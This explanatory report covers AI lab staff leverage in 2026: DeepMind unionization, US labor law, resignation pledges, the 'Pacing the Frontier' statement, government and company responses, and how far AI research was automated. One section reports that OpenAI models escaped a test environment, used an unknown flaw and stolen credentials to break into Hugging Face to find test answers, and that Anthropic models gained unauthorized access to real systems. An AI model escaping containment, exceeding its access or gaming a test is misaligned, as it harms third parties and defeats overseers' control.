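The union could still press its other demands by calling a strike. But British law protects strikers only when the dispute is mainly about employment matters, such as pay, discipline and the duties of a job. A dispute over whether an engineer must work on weapons would probably qualify, but one over whether Google should sell to the Pentagon at all might not.

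Of the demands, the individual right to refuse therefore fits labor law best and is the easiest for Google to grant. If ten people decline a military project, a manager can assign it to someone else. The right would limit what Google sells only if most of the people with the necessary skill used it.

One resignation has perhaps achieved more so far than the talks. Sofia Liguori, a DeepMind researcher who supported the union, quit because the company's military contracts did not, in Liguori's view, require enough human oversight of automated strikes. Liguori then made public an employment contract that bars researchers from disparaging DeepMind for the rest of their lives. Steinhorn reports that the company is now looking to amend those clauses, including in contracts already signed. This would be a small concession for Google and would not change its military contracts, but former staff could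 testify or speak to journalists with less fear of a lawsuit. Steinhorn's sources all favor the union, so their description of management as "timid" may partly reflect what they hope is true.

### What American law allows

The DeepMind organizers hope that staff at OpenAI and Anthropic will copy them in Britain, but most of those companies' researchers work in the United States, where unions are rare in the industry. Steinhorn cites official figures showing that 3.7% of workers in computing and mathematical jobs are unionized.

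An American union normally needs majority support within a defined group of employees before an employer must bargain with it. *Could unions be an underrated driver for AI safety policy?* points out that a 49% vote leaves workers with no legally protected union. Employees can still organize without their employer's recognition. The Alphabet Workers Union, which Google staff founded in 2021, has negotiated agreements for contractors even though Alphabet does not bargain with it.

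Under the National Labor Relations Act of 1935, a recognized union could make the employer bargain over wages, hours and "other terms and conditions of employment". Other subjects are optional, and the employer may decline to discuss them. A military contract or a decision to release a model would almost certainly be optional. A right to refuse certain assignments is more likely to count as a condition of employment. If a union called a strike to press a demand on an optional subject, the strikers would probably lose the law's protection.

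Researchers might have a stronger legal claim to bargain over their own replacement. In *Fibreboard* (1964), the Supreme Court held that a manufacturer should have bargained with its union before giving maintenance work to an outside contractor. A union could argue that handing research to AI systems is similar. The lab would reply that automating research changes the nature of its business, which is for management to decide, and it is hard to predict which side a court would favor. Even if the union won, the lab would only have to bargain in good faith and could go ahead after a genuine deadlock. Bargaining would therefore delay the change somewhat and perhaps secure better severance.

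The Act also leaves out supervisors, meaning people who use independent judgment to hire, fire, discipline or direct others on the employer's behalf. Supervisors may join a union, but the employer doesn't have to bargain over their jobs and can generally dismiss them for joining. Whether a "team lead" is a supervisor depends on their actual authority, not their title. Courts also exclude employees who help make the company's policy. In 1980 the Supreme Court applied that rule to professors at Yeshiva University because they largely decided what the university taught and how. The same rule might cover a senior researcher who chooses a lab's research directions, so the people with the most research taste are among the most likely to fall outside the union.

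Strikers also risk being permanently replaced. In *NLRB v. Mackay Radio* (1938), the Supreme Court said that an employer may hire replacements during an economic strike, which is a strike over pay or other bargaining aims, and need not dismiss them when the strike ends. The strikers have priority for later vacancies, but this may not help them if none open up.

The rule is different when employees strike over an unfair labor practice, such as firing organizers or refusing to bargain over wages. Those strikers can get their jobs back when they offer to return, even if the employer must dismiss their replacements. But the parties often disagree about which kind of strike it is, and a ruling can take years. Employees who stay at work but deliberately do only part of their job generally have no protection, so the employer can fire them.

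Matt Bruenig, a labor lawyer, is more optimistic. He largely disagreed with a pessimistic online essay about these rules and moved its author toward thinking that a union at an AI lab was possible. Other supporters note that a union contract can address many of researchers' fears by requiring good cause for dismissal, protecting shares during a strike, or helping people whose visas depend on their jobs. The union can also build a fund to pay strikers.

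The optimists also have a good point that an employer may agree to limits on a Pentagon contract, even though this is an optional subject that the law lets it refuse to discuss. A union whose members are hard enough to replace could win such limits in exchange for dropping a demand on pay.

The scarcity of experienced researchers also makes the right to replace strikers, recognized in *Mackay*, less useful to labs. A telegraph company could find other operators, but a lab that lost 200 core researchers to a strike could not hire 200 more with the same experience. The right would become much more useful once AI systems could do the strikers' work.

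### What a refusal would cost staff

Researchers from abroad have the most to lose. Someone on an H-1B, a common American visa for skilled workers, generally has up to 60 days after losing a job to find another sponsor, change status or leave the country. Top researchers could probably find a sponsor in a week, but a lesser-known engineer might not, particularly if hundreds of colleagues were looking at the same time.

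Nonprofits could offer to hire people who resigned on principle, and donors could pay the legal bills. But the jobs would have to involve real work, because an employer can't sponsor someone for a visa and then give them nothing to do. A small organization would also struggle to hire dozens of highly paid specialists at once.

Few employees will resign over a lab contract they merely dislike, because nearly all of them would forfeit unvested equity. Labs usually grant shares that vest, or become the employee's property, in stages, often over four years, and an employee who leaves early loses the rest. Someone with a $4 million grant that vests evenly over four years would give up $3 million by leaving after the first year.

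There is also a moral argument against quitting. A researcher who quits may be replaced by someone who is almost as good at making models more capable and cares much less about how anyone uses them. On this view, a worried researcher should stay, speak up, and wait until many colleagues are ready to act. The argument is strongest for people the lab could easily replace. But it can also justify staying through every broken promise, and someone with $3 million in unvested shares has a financial reason to accept it.

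### What the talent market gives back

Researchers whom other labs want to hire have less to lose. Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem*, from August 2026, describes a small group who can work almost anywhere they choose. Noam Shazeer had left Google for OpenAI, and John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for work at DeepMind, had gone to Anthropic. Meta had quickly lost several of the expensive recruits to its superintelligence group. Lilian Weng became the fourth co-founder to leave the startup Thinking Machines within a year, and was reportedly rejoining OpenAI to work on recursive self-improvement.

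Lovely writes that leading researchers can command pay packages worth a billion dollars. That is surely true of very few people, but many more can already afford to quit. A lab that badly wants to hire someone can also offer new shares to replace those they would forfeit. British courts, unlike California's, enforce reasonable non-compete clauses, which puts London staff at a disadvantage.

According to Axios, these people want computing power, freedom in their research and influence over what the lab builds, as well as money. An employer that ignores their views on military work therefore risks losing some of them even if it pays well. DeepMind has gone years without layoffs, and union supporters told Steinhorn that its human resources department worries a great deal about people leaving.

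Most tech workers are in a much weaker position. Jacobin's *Tech Workers’ Leverage Over Employers Is Shifting* (2026) argues that their bargaining power has eroded in recent years, especially because of AI, and Google employees told Nolan that layoffs and cost-cutting had weakened theirs. Companies can still be in a bidding war for a few hundred stars, so the 1,000 or so people in the proposed DeepMind union probably vary enormously in how much the company would miss them. A reader replying to mhdempsey's essay went further, arguing that safety researchers may never have had any leverage.

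Staff can move easily between labs, but this gives them less influence over governments than over employers, because the new lab may also sell to the Pentagon. Leaving the industry would deprive the government of more of their work, but no competitor would replace the shares they gave up.

Some researchers told Axios that they think they have limited and shrinking time to earn a premium for their expertise. Some may respond by organizing, as the DeepMind employees who spoke to Steinhorn want to do before companies can call researchers replaceable. Others may prefer to collect as much equity as possible, which would give them more to lose from a strike.

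### How a resignation pledge would work

A conditional pledge is an attempt to get the force of a mass resignation without asking anyone to go first. It could work like this:

1. Staff agree on a single public text that lists the acts over which they would resign.
2. They sign it privately with a third party, such as a law firm, which checks that they work at the lab and keeps their names secret.
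3. The pledge takes effect once enough people have signed. The third party then tells the employer how many signatures it holds, without names.
4. If the lab crosses one of the red lines, an agreed referee confirms it and the signers resign together.

A single text matters because an employer could dismiss hundreds of slightly different personal promises. The threshold matters because of what each person can expect the others to do. Suppose a lab has 100 core researchers, and its managers would cancel a contract if 40 of them left. Leaving costs each researcher $3 million in shares, while each would willingly give up $5 million to see the contract canceled. Without a pledge, one researcher's choice looks like this:

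| Others who leave | Result of leaving | Result of staying |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | Lose $3 million, contract continues | Nothing changes |
| 39 | Net gain worth $2 million, contract canceled | Nothing changes |
| 60 | Net gain worth $2 million, contract canceled | Gain worth $5 million, contract canceled |

A researcher who expects only ten colleagues to leave should stay. If all 100 researchers expect that, they all stay and the contract continues, even though each of them would give up the shares to stop it.

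The pledge changes the first row. If only ten others sign, a researcher who signs loses nothing, because the pledge never takes effect and the employer never learns who signed. If 40 sign and the threat alone persuades the managers, the contract ends and nobody gives up shares. The OpenAI staff letter of 2023 had a similar effect, though its signers acted openly and Microsoft had offered them jobs.

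The last row remains a problem because a researcher who expects 60 colleagues to sign would rather let them take the risk. A higher threshold makes each signature more likely to be needed but also makes the pledge less likely to take effect.

Signers might also fail to follow through. Once a lab has signed a contract and made clear that it won't reverse course, resigning costs a signer $3 million and achieves little, so managers may suspect a bluff. A court is unlikely to order a signer to quit. Each signer could make the threat more believable by depositing a large sum that would go to charity if they stayed, though surely fewer people would sign.

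The employer would want to know who had signed, because forty researchers who train the main model are a serious threat, while forty people from across the company may not be. The third party could report totals by team, but for a team of five that would nearly identify the signers.

A pledge at one lab also helps its competitors. *Could unions be an underrated driver for AI safety policy?* notes that if a union slows its own company, a company without one becomes more likely to build the most advanced AI first. A pledge that took effect only when staff at several labs had signed would avoid this, but the staff would first have to agree on what they objected to. One DeepMind employee told Steinhorn that American colleagues worry more about AI destroying humanity than about military contracts.

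### Where to draw the red lines

An employer facing a believable pledge would try to get as much as it could without triggering the resignations. Suppose losing the 40 signers would cost the lab $500 million. A contract for fully autonomous weapons would bring in $200 million, so accepting it would leave the lab $300 million worse off. But a contract for a system that has an officer approve 200 targets on a screen with one click would bring in $180 million. If the signers have pledged to resign only over weapons that kill "without human approval", the lab can take the second contract and keep its staff. The pledge would then cost the lab $20 million and change very little on the battlefield.

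Signers could rule out that contract by requiring a person to review each target separately, but the lab's lawyers would then look for another gap, perhaps by calling the product "decision support". Vague wording causes a different problem. Google says nobody should use AI for autonomous weapons "without appropriate human oversight". If a pledge used those words, the signers would be left arguing about what counts as appropriate while the lab carried on.

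Much of the relevant work is also classified, so a referee might never learn that a lab had crossed a line. Red lines about visible events would be easier to enforce. For example, the pledge could apply whenever the lab signs a defense contract and does not publish its limits on surveillance within 30 days. The signers would not need to find out what an agency did with the model, though they would still have to trust that the published limits were the real ones.

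The last difficulty is timing. A pledge to resign over a minor breach is not believable, because nobody will give up millions of dollars for that. But if the signers wait for an unmistakable breach, they may be too late. For example, a pledge to resign when a lab first trains a model without human researchers would take effect just as the lab stopped needing the signers.

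## July to December 2026: public appeals by staff and what governments did

Staff got much more attention by speaking in public than through strikes and resignation pledges, which were still mostly plans in late 2026. In July more than 1,100 employees of competing labs asked the US government to prepare for a possible slowdown in AI development, and in September a researcher quit Anthropic with a warning that reached more than 100 million people. Governments and labs then took several steps that resembled what staff wanted. It is hard to show that staff caused them, partly because AI models had broken into another company's computers that summer, which could also have prompted these steps.

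### The "Pacing the Frontier" statement

*Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement by employees of frontier AI companies, came out on July 28. The signers wrote that leading labs think they may be close to automating AI research, and that progress could then become too fast for people to understand or control the results. They argued that society might need a way to gain time, but that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone, and nobody yet has the means to slow everyone down together. They therefore asked the US government to support international work on technology and institutions that would make it possible to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

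By the end of the first day, 1,134 people had signed, 867 under their own names, according to a copy of the list that akrolsmir (2026) saved in *Pacing the Frontier*. Notebookcheck's *OpenAI and Anthropic staff ask Washington to slow AI down* reported that the total had passed 1,290 by July 30, and the programmer Willison counted 1,324 a few days later. The total barely grew after that. The organizers had evidently recruited most of the signers before publishing anything.

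Many signers were very senior, including Dario Amodei and four other co-founders of Anthropic, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao, and Anca Dragan, who leads AI safety at Google. OpenAI and Anthropic also endorsed the statement as companies.

Most staff did not sign. Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, reproduced a count by Andrew Trask from the first evening:

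| Company | Share who signed | Signers | Staff, from LinkedIn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 9.8% | 546 | 5,567 |
| OpenAI | 3.3% | 350 | 10,473 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.9% | 199 | 10,219 |

The LinkedIn headcount for OpenAI looks much too high, since the company planned to have only about 8,000 employees by December. The true share of its staff who signed was probably 5% or 6%. Hardly anyone from xAI seems to have signed. By contrast, nearly all of OpenAI's staff signed the 2023 letter demanding Sam Altman's return.

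### What the signers did not ask for

Some news reports wrongly said that the signers wanted AI development to slow down immediately. A CNN story carried by ABC7 Los Angeles, *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026), said they had "urged the US government to slow the pace" of development. Notebookcheck made the same mistake in its headline, although both articles later described the actual request.

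The signers wanted governments to be able to slow AI development later, if necessary. *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026) and *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) both reported this correctly on the first day. Peter Wildeford, a policy researcher who had talked to many of the signers, told Nolan that "they don't want a pause". Altman may have added to the confusion by saying on a podcast the same day that the world might have to pace AI development.

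The difference matters when judging what the statement achieved, because a government could do everything the signers asked without delaying any model, by funding research into how countries might check each other's data centers.

Some signers wanted to go further than the shared text. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that the world must coordinate to slow the race, and Gao's colleague Micah Carroll thought an internationally agreed slowdown or even an indefinite ban might soon be urgent. Another OpenAI employee, who posts as viemccoy, signed but opposed any attempt to stop AI development.

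### A resignation in September

On September 8, Jacob Coxon announced on X that he had quit Anthropic. He had spent three years researching how to train models, first at OpenAI and then for four months at Anthropic. He wrote that the two companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives", according to the Associated Press's *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026). He also gave up his Anthropic shares.

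Researchers had left labs with similar warnings before, but this time two senior employees still at Anthropic publicly agreed (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*). Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's alignment science, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10% and said Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team, wrote in a personal capacity that employees worried more the more senior they were.

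Coxon had been at Anthropic for four months and the company could easily do without him, so he had almost no leverage in the strict sense. He had influence because he had worked at two labs and because colleagues who could have contradicted him agreed with him. Giving up the shares probably also helped, because it made the warning harder to dismiss as marketing.

Dozens of members of Congress, most of them Democrats, called for action within days, according to *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026). Senator Bernie Sanders promised a bill to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence, while Representative Anna Paulina Luna, a Republican, wanted a special session. Others proposed a bipartisan committee to study AI. But one senior Democrat said of Coxon, "I think he's wrong", and added that people who make extreme predictions usually lose credibility.

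The Republican leaders who controlled the House did not act. Speaker Mike Johnson warned against smothering innovation, and the House had only four working days left before a six-week recess. Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* that by September 16 the chance to pass anything before the November elections was essentially gone.

The News International's *Anthropic insider's viral resignation reaches congress* (2026) credits Coxon with getting three senators, Ted Cruz, Amy Klobuchar and John Thune, behind one safety bill. The dates make this doubtful, because only two days after Coxon's post, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators from both parties might introduce a bill the following week. This was probably the same bill, and if so, they must have started on it before the post. *AI risk warnings belie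 lack of consensus in Congress* (Gold and Wu, 2026) also reported that senators were still far from agreement on September 14.

Coxon and his colleagues seem to have made lawmakers more eager to promote bills they already had, and this more modest claim is better supported. In a later article, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (2026), Solender wrote that the warnings had "breathed new life" into existing proposals. One was a bill by Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran that would require AI systems to have a switch for humans to turn them off.

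### The July break-in as a rival explanation

About a week before "Pacing the Frontier" appeared, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. The two were the newly released GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research model. By Nolan's account, they found a previously unknown software flaw that got them onto the open internet, then used stolen credentials and further flaws to reach Hugging Face's systems. They were looking for the answers to the test they were taking. Anthropic soon disclosed that its models had also gained unauthorized access to real systems.

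These events might have led governments to do much of what they did next even if staff had kept quiet. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal cited them as a reason to vote on a bill for federal monitoring of AI, writing that incidents of "rogue AI agent swarms" had removed any lingering doubt about the danger. Staff also didn't need to reveal the break-in, because Hugging Face had detected it and reported it to the police before OpenAI traced it to its own tests.

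The break-in may also have helped the staff statement. Nolan describes widespread alarm inside the labs, which presumably made some people more willing to sign. But the idea for the statement was probably older than the break-in. The text is about automated research and does not mention the break-in, and Anthropic had published a warning about automated research in June.

Congress most likely reacted when it did because the incidents and the staff warnings made each other more convincing. Marks cited the break-ins when supporting Coxon, and a lawmaker who had read about them in July had more reason to believe a researcher in September. The incidents alone don't explain the timing, because lawmakers had known about the Hugging Face break-in since July, yet Solender describes a burst of new activity in the week after Coxon's post. Staff warnings alone don't explain the reaction well either,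 because earlier resignations over safety had produced no federal law and much less alarm.

The Trump administration had also started to control frontier models before either event, so its concern about them did not begin with a staff petition. It had barred foreigners from Anthropic's best models in June and had made OpenAI delay the full release of GPT-5.6.

### The Institute for Progress report

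The clearest response to the July statement came from the Institute for Progress, a think tank, whose August 6 report opened with the statement and assessed the signers' claims one by one. It found some evidence that labs were getting closer to fully automated research, but judged that the claims about danger and the case for pacing rested more on argument than on measurement. It still considered the risks serious enough to prepare for.

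The institute then defined "pacing" more precisely. The government would identify the kinds of automated research most likely to cause severe harm and set a threshold for each. A lab that crossed one would have an incentive to move computing power and people from that research into safety work or into spreading existing AI. Under this scheme, AI could still improve much faster than it does today.

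Most of the report's 23 recommendations would be useful even if research automation stalled. They include laws that protect whistleblowers and require labs to report incidents, a consortium to develop ways to check what AI chips are doing, and a data center built so that outsiders could verify how it is used. The institute also wants American officials to discuss risk guidelines with China while tightening chip export controls.

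Staff clearly had influence here, because the institute explicitly set out to test their argument. But much of the work had probably begun earlier, since nine days is too short to produce 23 detailed recommendations from scratch. The institute also has no power to carry out its recommendations.

### The heads of state

On September 21, leaders from 20 countries and the European Commission published *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) on the Finnish president's website. The original signers included the leaders of Germany, Canada, Australia and South Africa, but not those of the United States, China, Britain or France. A day later the total was 21 countries, according to *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026).

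The leaders called for mandatory testing before release, independent evaluation and shared reports of serious incidents. They also proposed exploring an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and bring governments together when AI reached certain capability thresholds. This proposal resembles the tools that staff had requested in July, though the leaders did not ask for a way to slow AI development.

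Some of the leaders' wording is also very close to that of the staff statement. In July the signers had written, "To realize AI's potential, industry, government, and society at large may need" a way to gain time. The leaders wrote, "To realise AI's potential, industry, governments and society must act now." Both texts then mention addressing risks and strengthening oversight. Whoever drafted the leaders' call had very likely read the staff statement or something based on it.

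However, the leaders first cited AI systems that had evaded safeguards and broken into real systems, and only then the warnings of "leading scientists and executives". Staff probably influenced how the leaders described the problem, but the incidents may have done more to make them act. Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, also pointed to the incidents. In *We must pressure AI companies* (2026), Brakel welcomed the call but wanted governments to press companies to limit recursive self-improvement immediately, which went well beyond what staff had asked for as a group.

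Two days after the leaders' call, the heads of major AI firms made their own appeal to the United Nations to regulate their technology, according to AsiaOne's *Tech leaders to UN* (2026). The effect of a staff petition is hard to separate from that of a chief executive who signed it and then went to New York to make the appeal.

The link between staff appeals and the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security is weaker. The Paris Call came after the appeals, but I know of no evidence that they led to it. Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed it on November 9. They promised to share alerts about serious incidents and to allow outside testing "where appropriate", but set no deadlines or common risk limits, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). The United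 States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

### Three bills in Congress

By December 4, members of Congress had three serious proposals for regulating frontier AI (Hashim, Irwin and Ford 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*). None had become law, but each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models.

The FRONTIER Act predates the staff appeals. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan had a draft in June, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Obernolte introduced the bill on July 23, five days before "Pacing the Frontier" appeared, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Staff may still have affected later versions. The June draft would have overridden state laws for three years, whereas Trahan's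 December version would leave stronger state laws in place. Hashim and colleagues call this a remarkable shift in what is politically acceptable. It happened during a summer and autumn of staff warnings, but the break-ins and an election also happened in those months.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require companies to get government approval before releasing an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues say this would in effect put the Trump administration's existing practice into law. If so, the administration's interventions in June and July are a more obvious source for the bill than the staff statement.

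The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, comes closest to the staff's July request. It would let the government require limits on how fast AI capabilities grow, place government evaluators inside the labs, and make developers liable for certain harms their models cause. Most of these measures would take 18 months to start. The resemblance suggests the staff may have influenced the draft, but lawmakers could have got the idea from executives or from the Institute for Progress.

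### President Trump's changing statements

Trump dismissed the warnings at first. On September 14 he called the idea of AI destroying humanity a "hoax" and asked when "the Leaders of an Industry" had ever demanded regulation that would ruin them. He was therefore responding at least partly to executives. Several of them had just backed an essay by Amodei urging companies to slow down, as White describes in *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development*.

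Three weeks later Trump announced a task force called the Super Intelligence Force (Washington Examiner, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force'*, 2026). In early November he told reporters "I don't mind guardrails", provided they did not leave the United States far behind China (Reuters, *Trump says AI risks can be managed*, 2026). But on November 19 he told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation" (Bloomberg, *Trump warns against robust regulations*, 2026).

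The task force went further than these statements might suggest, giving frontier developers until December 31 to hire outside safety auditors, according to Hashim and colleagues. Amodei and many safety advocates had publicly supported independent audits, so staff were at most one influence among several. Trump changed his tone after the staff appeals, but he did not attribute the changes to staff in his reported remarks.

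### What the companies did

Staff may have had a little more effect on their employers. OpenAI and Anthropic paused some of their work after the break-ins, and Nolan attributes this partly to the growing concern that the July statement expressed. The Associated Press connects the pauses only to the break-ins, which seems the simpler explanation. OpenAI's pause did not last long. The company told reporters that on August 28 it had begun training a model significantly more powerful than any it had released.

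On November 30 Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that labs agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. A lab would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit, and the labs would revise the limits over time. Pachocki suggested measuring progress by perplexity, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026).

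Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. The model reads a passage and assigns a probability to each next word. For a passage of *N* words, perplexity is exp(−(1/*N*) Σ ln *p*ᵢ), where *p*ᵢ is the probability the model gave to the word that came next. A model that always gives the right word a one-in-ten chance has a perplexity of 10. Lower perplexity means better prediction, so a limit on capability would set a minimum perplexity.

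Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's perplexity figures and offered to work with OpenAI, but argued that labs could easily game the measure. Perplexity also misses much of what makes a model capable, because after a model has learned to predict text, a lab can improve it through reinforcement learning, which rewards it for completing tasks. A lab at the perplexity limit could keep making its model more capable this way, and Kaplan expected the limit to push labs to do so.

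Amodei also proposed a pause of 60 to 90 days before a lab uses a new model to develop the next one, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026), which summarizes an Axios report. The proposal fits the July request well because it applies specifically to automated AI development. Amodei also had a separate reason to propose it, since Anthropic had recently said it had met its own threshold for AI-accelerated progress.

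Pachocki, Kaplan and Amodei had all signed "Pacing the Frontier", and by December they were arguing about how to do what it had asked governments to prepare for. John Schulman, another signer, had urged labs in July to start designing mechanisms for this without waiting for the government. The statement is more clearly connected to these proposals than to the bills in Congress. But Pachocki, Kaplan and Amodei run companies or their research, and they could have made the same proposals without a petition.

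### Whether staff were challenging anyone

An employee takes little risk by signing a statement that the chief executive has also signed. Only 24% of those who signed the July statement on its first day withheld their names, compared with about half at one point for February's "We Will Not Be Divided". The July statement therefore can't show whether staff would defy their employers, or whether the employers would give in.

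The executives' support also made the appeal easier to dismiss as self-interest. David Sacks, a White House adviser, called Amodei's later proposal regulatory capture, meaning an industry shapes the rules for its own benefit. Big labs could afford audits and pauses that might put a smaller competitor out of business, so the suspicion is reasonable. It applies less to Coxon, who gave up shares to criticize two of the companies that would supposedly benefit.

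Supporters of the statement can reply that it was meant to persuade the government, and that having executives sign it helped. A lawmaker can dismiss one worried engineer more easily than the chief scientists of rival companies. Staff at Google and Meta also went further than their employers, which did not publicly endorse the statement when it appeared.

A better test came in October, when Politico published a draft AI bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) judged the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and thought it might make dangerous releases harder to stop than they already were. Anthropic had endorsed the July statement and hundreds of its employees had signed it, but the company still lobbied for a weaker law. To influence governments through their employer, staff would have to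 hold it to its position after the publicity fades, which they can't do with a signature alone.

### A vague request and a divided staff

The signers never defined "pace". The Institute for Progress complained that the word could cover many different policies. Nate Soares, who believes that superintelligence would probably kill everyone, accused the signers of "softpedaling". He pointed out that "emerging risks" could mean today's break-ins or the replacement of humanity by machines, and that readers and signers might understand the phrase differently.

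Mowshowitz defended the vagueness as necessary to get so many people to sign. Someone who thinks a slowdown is urgent and someone who thinks it will never be needed can both agree that the option should exist. That is a good defense of the statement as a first step, but the vagueness also means that almost any government action on AI safety, from a research grant to a licensing law, can look like a response. Staff who wanted to threaten consequences would need a demand specific enough for everyone to see whether the government had met it.

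Lab staff might struggle to agree on a common position. Coxon wrote that Anthropic's staff understand the dangers but feel locked in a race, because they think no rival would behave as responsibly. On that view, Anthropic could make things worse by slowing down alone. Shortly before signing the statement, Amodei argued that authoritarian governments must not build more powerful models than the United States does. Nobody has surveyed the large majority of staff who didn't sign, and some of them may want the United States to move faster.

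These groups could agree on the July request because it included the word "international". People who fear falling behind China can support a slowdown if China slows down too. But China called pacing a "Cold War tactic", according to TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’*. If China kept refusing, those who had signed because they expected a deal with it would probably no longer want American labs to slow down.

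## How much of AI research was automated by December 2026

The lab employees who asked in July for a way to pace AI thought automated research might be close. By December, AI systems were writing most of the code at the leading labs and could run many experiments once a person had set the goal. People still chose most research directions and ran the companies, and no lab had shown that it could build a successor model without them.

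Most of the detailed evidence comes from Anthropic, which often used its own models to make the measurements. The company also has mixed motives, because fast automation appeals to investors but makes regulation more likely.

### Coding

In May 2026 Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase, up from the low single digits before the company launched its coding agent in February 2025. The share was over 90% by the time of Anthropic's share-sale filing in October, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026).

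Anthropic also measured how much code each engineer merged per day. The figure stayed flat from 2021 to 2024, then rose in 2025, when Claude began running code as well as suggesting it. By the second quarter of 2026 it was eight times its 2024 level. The company warned that this increase "almost certainly" overstates the gain in productivity.

Other labs have made similar but vaguer statements. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) quotes OpenAI as saying it uses AI in practically all parts of the company, and Google as saying it uses AI in almost all work that involves writing code, but neither statement includes a percentage.

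### Why code volume is a poor guide

The eightfold rise in code may reflect a much smaller rise in research output. Suppose researchers used to spend half their time coding and half on work that AI doesn't speed up, such as planning and discussing results, and every finding needs both in fixed proportion. If coding became instant, they could produce twice as many findings, which would need only twice as much code. A reader made this point in reply to Kwa, a researcher who had tried to work out what the eightfold figure implied. On these assumptions, much of the extra code would be wordier, less valuable or for jobs nobody would have bothered with before.

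In one example from Anthropic, Claude made more than 800 fixes in April that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge thought a person would have needed four years to do this. But no manager would have assigned an engineer to it for that long, so the fixes, though useful, did not replace four years of human work.

Kwa (2026) was more impressed by the figure. If each line of code is as good and as concise as before, standard economic models imply that coding agents alone have more than doubled researchers' effective output. Some of Kwa's colleagues disagree with the modeling, and the assumption about quality is in doubt. Many Anthropic staff think Claude's code was worse than human code in late 2025 and about equal by mid-2026.

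A lab could also have AI write all its code and still need every researcher it has, because someone must decide what the code is for and whether it worked. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human review had become the bottleneck at Anthropic. The company also uses Claude to review code, but its tests on past changes showed that Claude would have caught only about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on the company's chatbot website.

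### How much faster staff think they work

In March 2026 Anthropic polled 130 employees from its research teams. The median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview as without AI. Anthropic thought the true figure was somewhat lower. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* was also skeptical and called for more credible measurements.

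METR (2026), a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates frontier models, ran a similar survey and warned that people struggle to answer complicated questions about quantities accurately. Timing people directly has problems too. In a METR (2026) study of software developers, 30% to 50% withheld some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. The study therefore missed the tasks where AI helped most, and the measured speedup was probably too low.

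All these figures compare people who have AI with people who don't. A government that wanted to replace lab staff would need to know how AI performs without people, and there is much less evidence on that. Anthropic had concluded by early 2026 that its models could not replace entry-level researchers, but METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* shows that this conclusion rested mainly on a survey of 16 staff.

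### Running experiments

AI is strongest when someone has set the goal and the measure of success. Anthropic gives each new model code that trains a small AI system and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while passing the same checks. Claude Opus 4 averaged a threefold speedup in May 2025, and Mythos Preview reached about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach a fourfold speedup.

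In a second test, Claude had more freedom. It worked on whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. A score of 0% meant that the strong model did only as well as its weak supervisor, and 100% meant that it did as well as if it had been trained on correct answers. Two researchers reached roughly 23% in about a week. A group of Claude agents reached 97% in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of computing. The agents proposed the hypotheses, designed every experiment and shared their findings with one another.

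People still chose the problem, which had an unusually clear score, and wrote the scoring rules. The agents' method also did not carry over cleanly to full-sized models. Still, the result shows that agents can do a whole research project of this kind, which is much more than running an experiment someone else has specified.

Results from everyday work were less dramatic. On the most open-ended coding tasks, Claude succeeded without correction 76% of the time in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months, although another copy of Claude graded the work. Chan and colleagues note that OpenAI's GPT-6 still failed some debugging tasks from the company's own research that experienced staff can complete in hours or days. One such failure could delay a training run that uses thousands of chips.

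### Choosing experiments and judging results

Anthropic also tested whether Claude could choose a better next step than a researcher. It took 129 moments from real work sessions in which the researcher had gone down an unproductive path, and showed models only the session up to that point. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, judged whose next step was better. The best model's step was judged better than the researcher's 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026.

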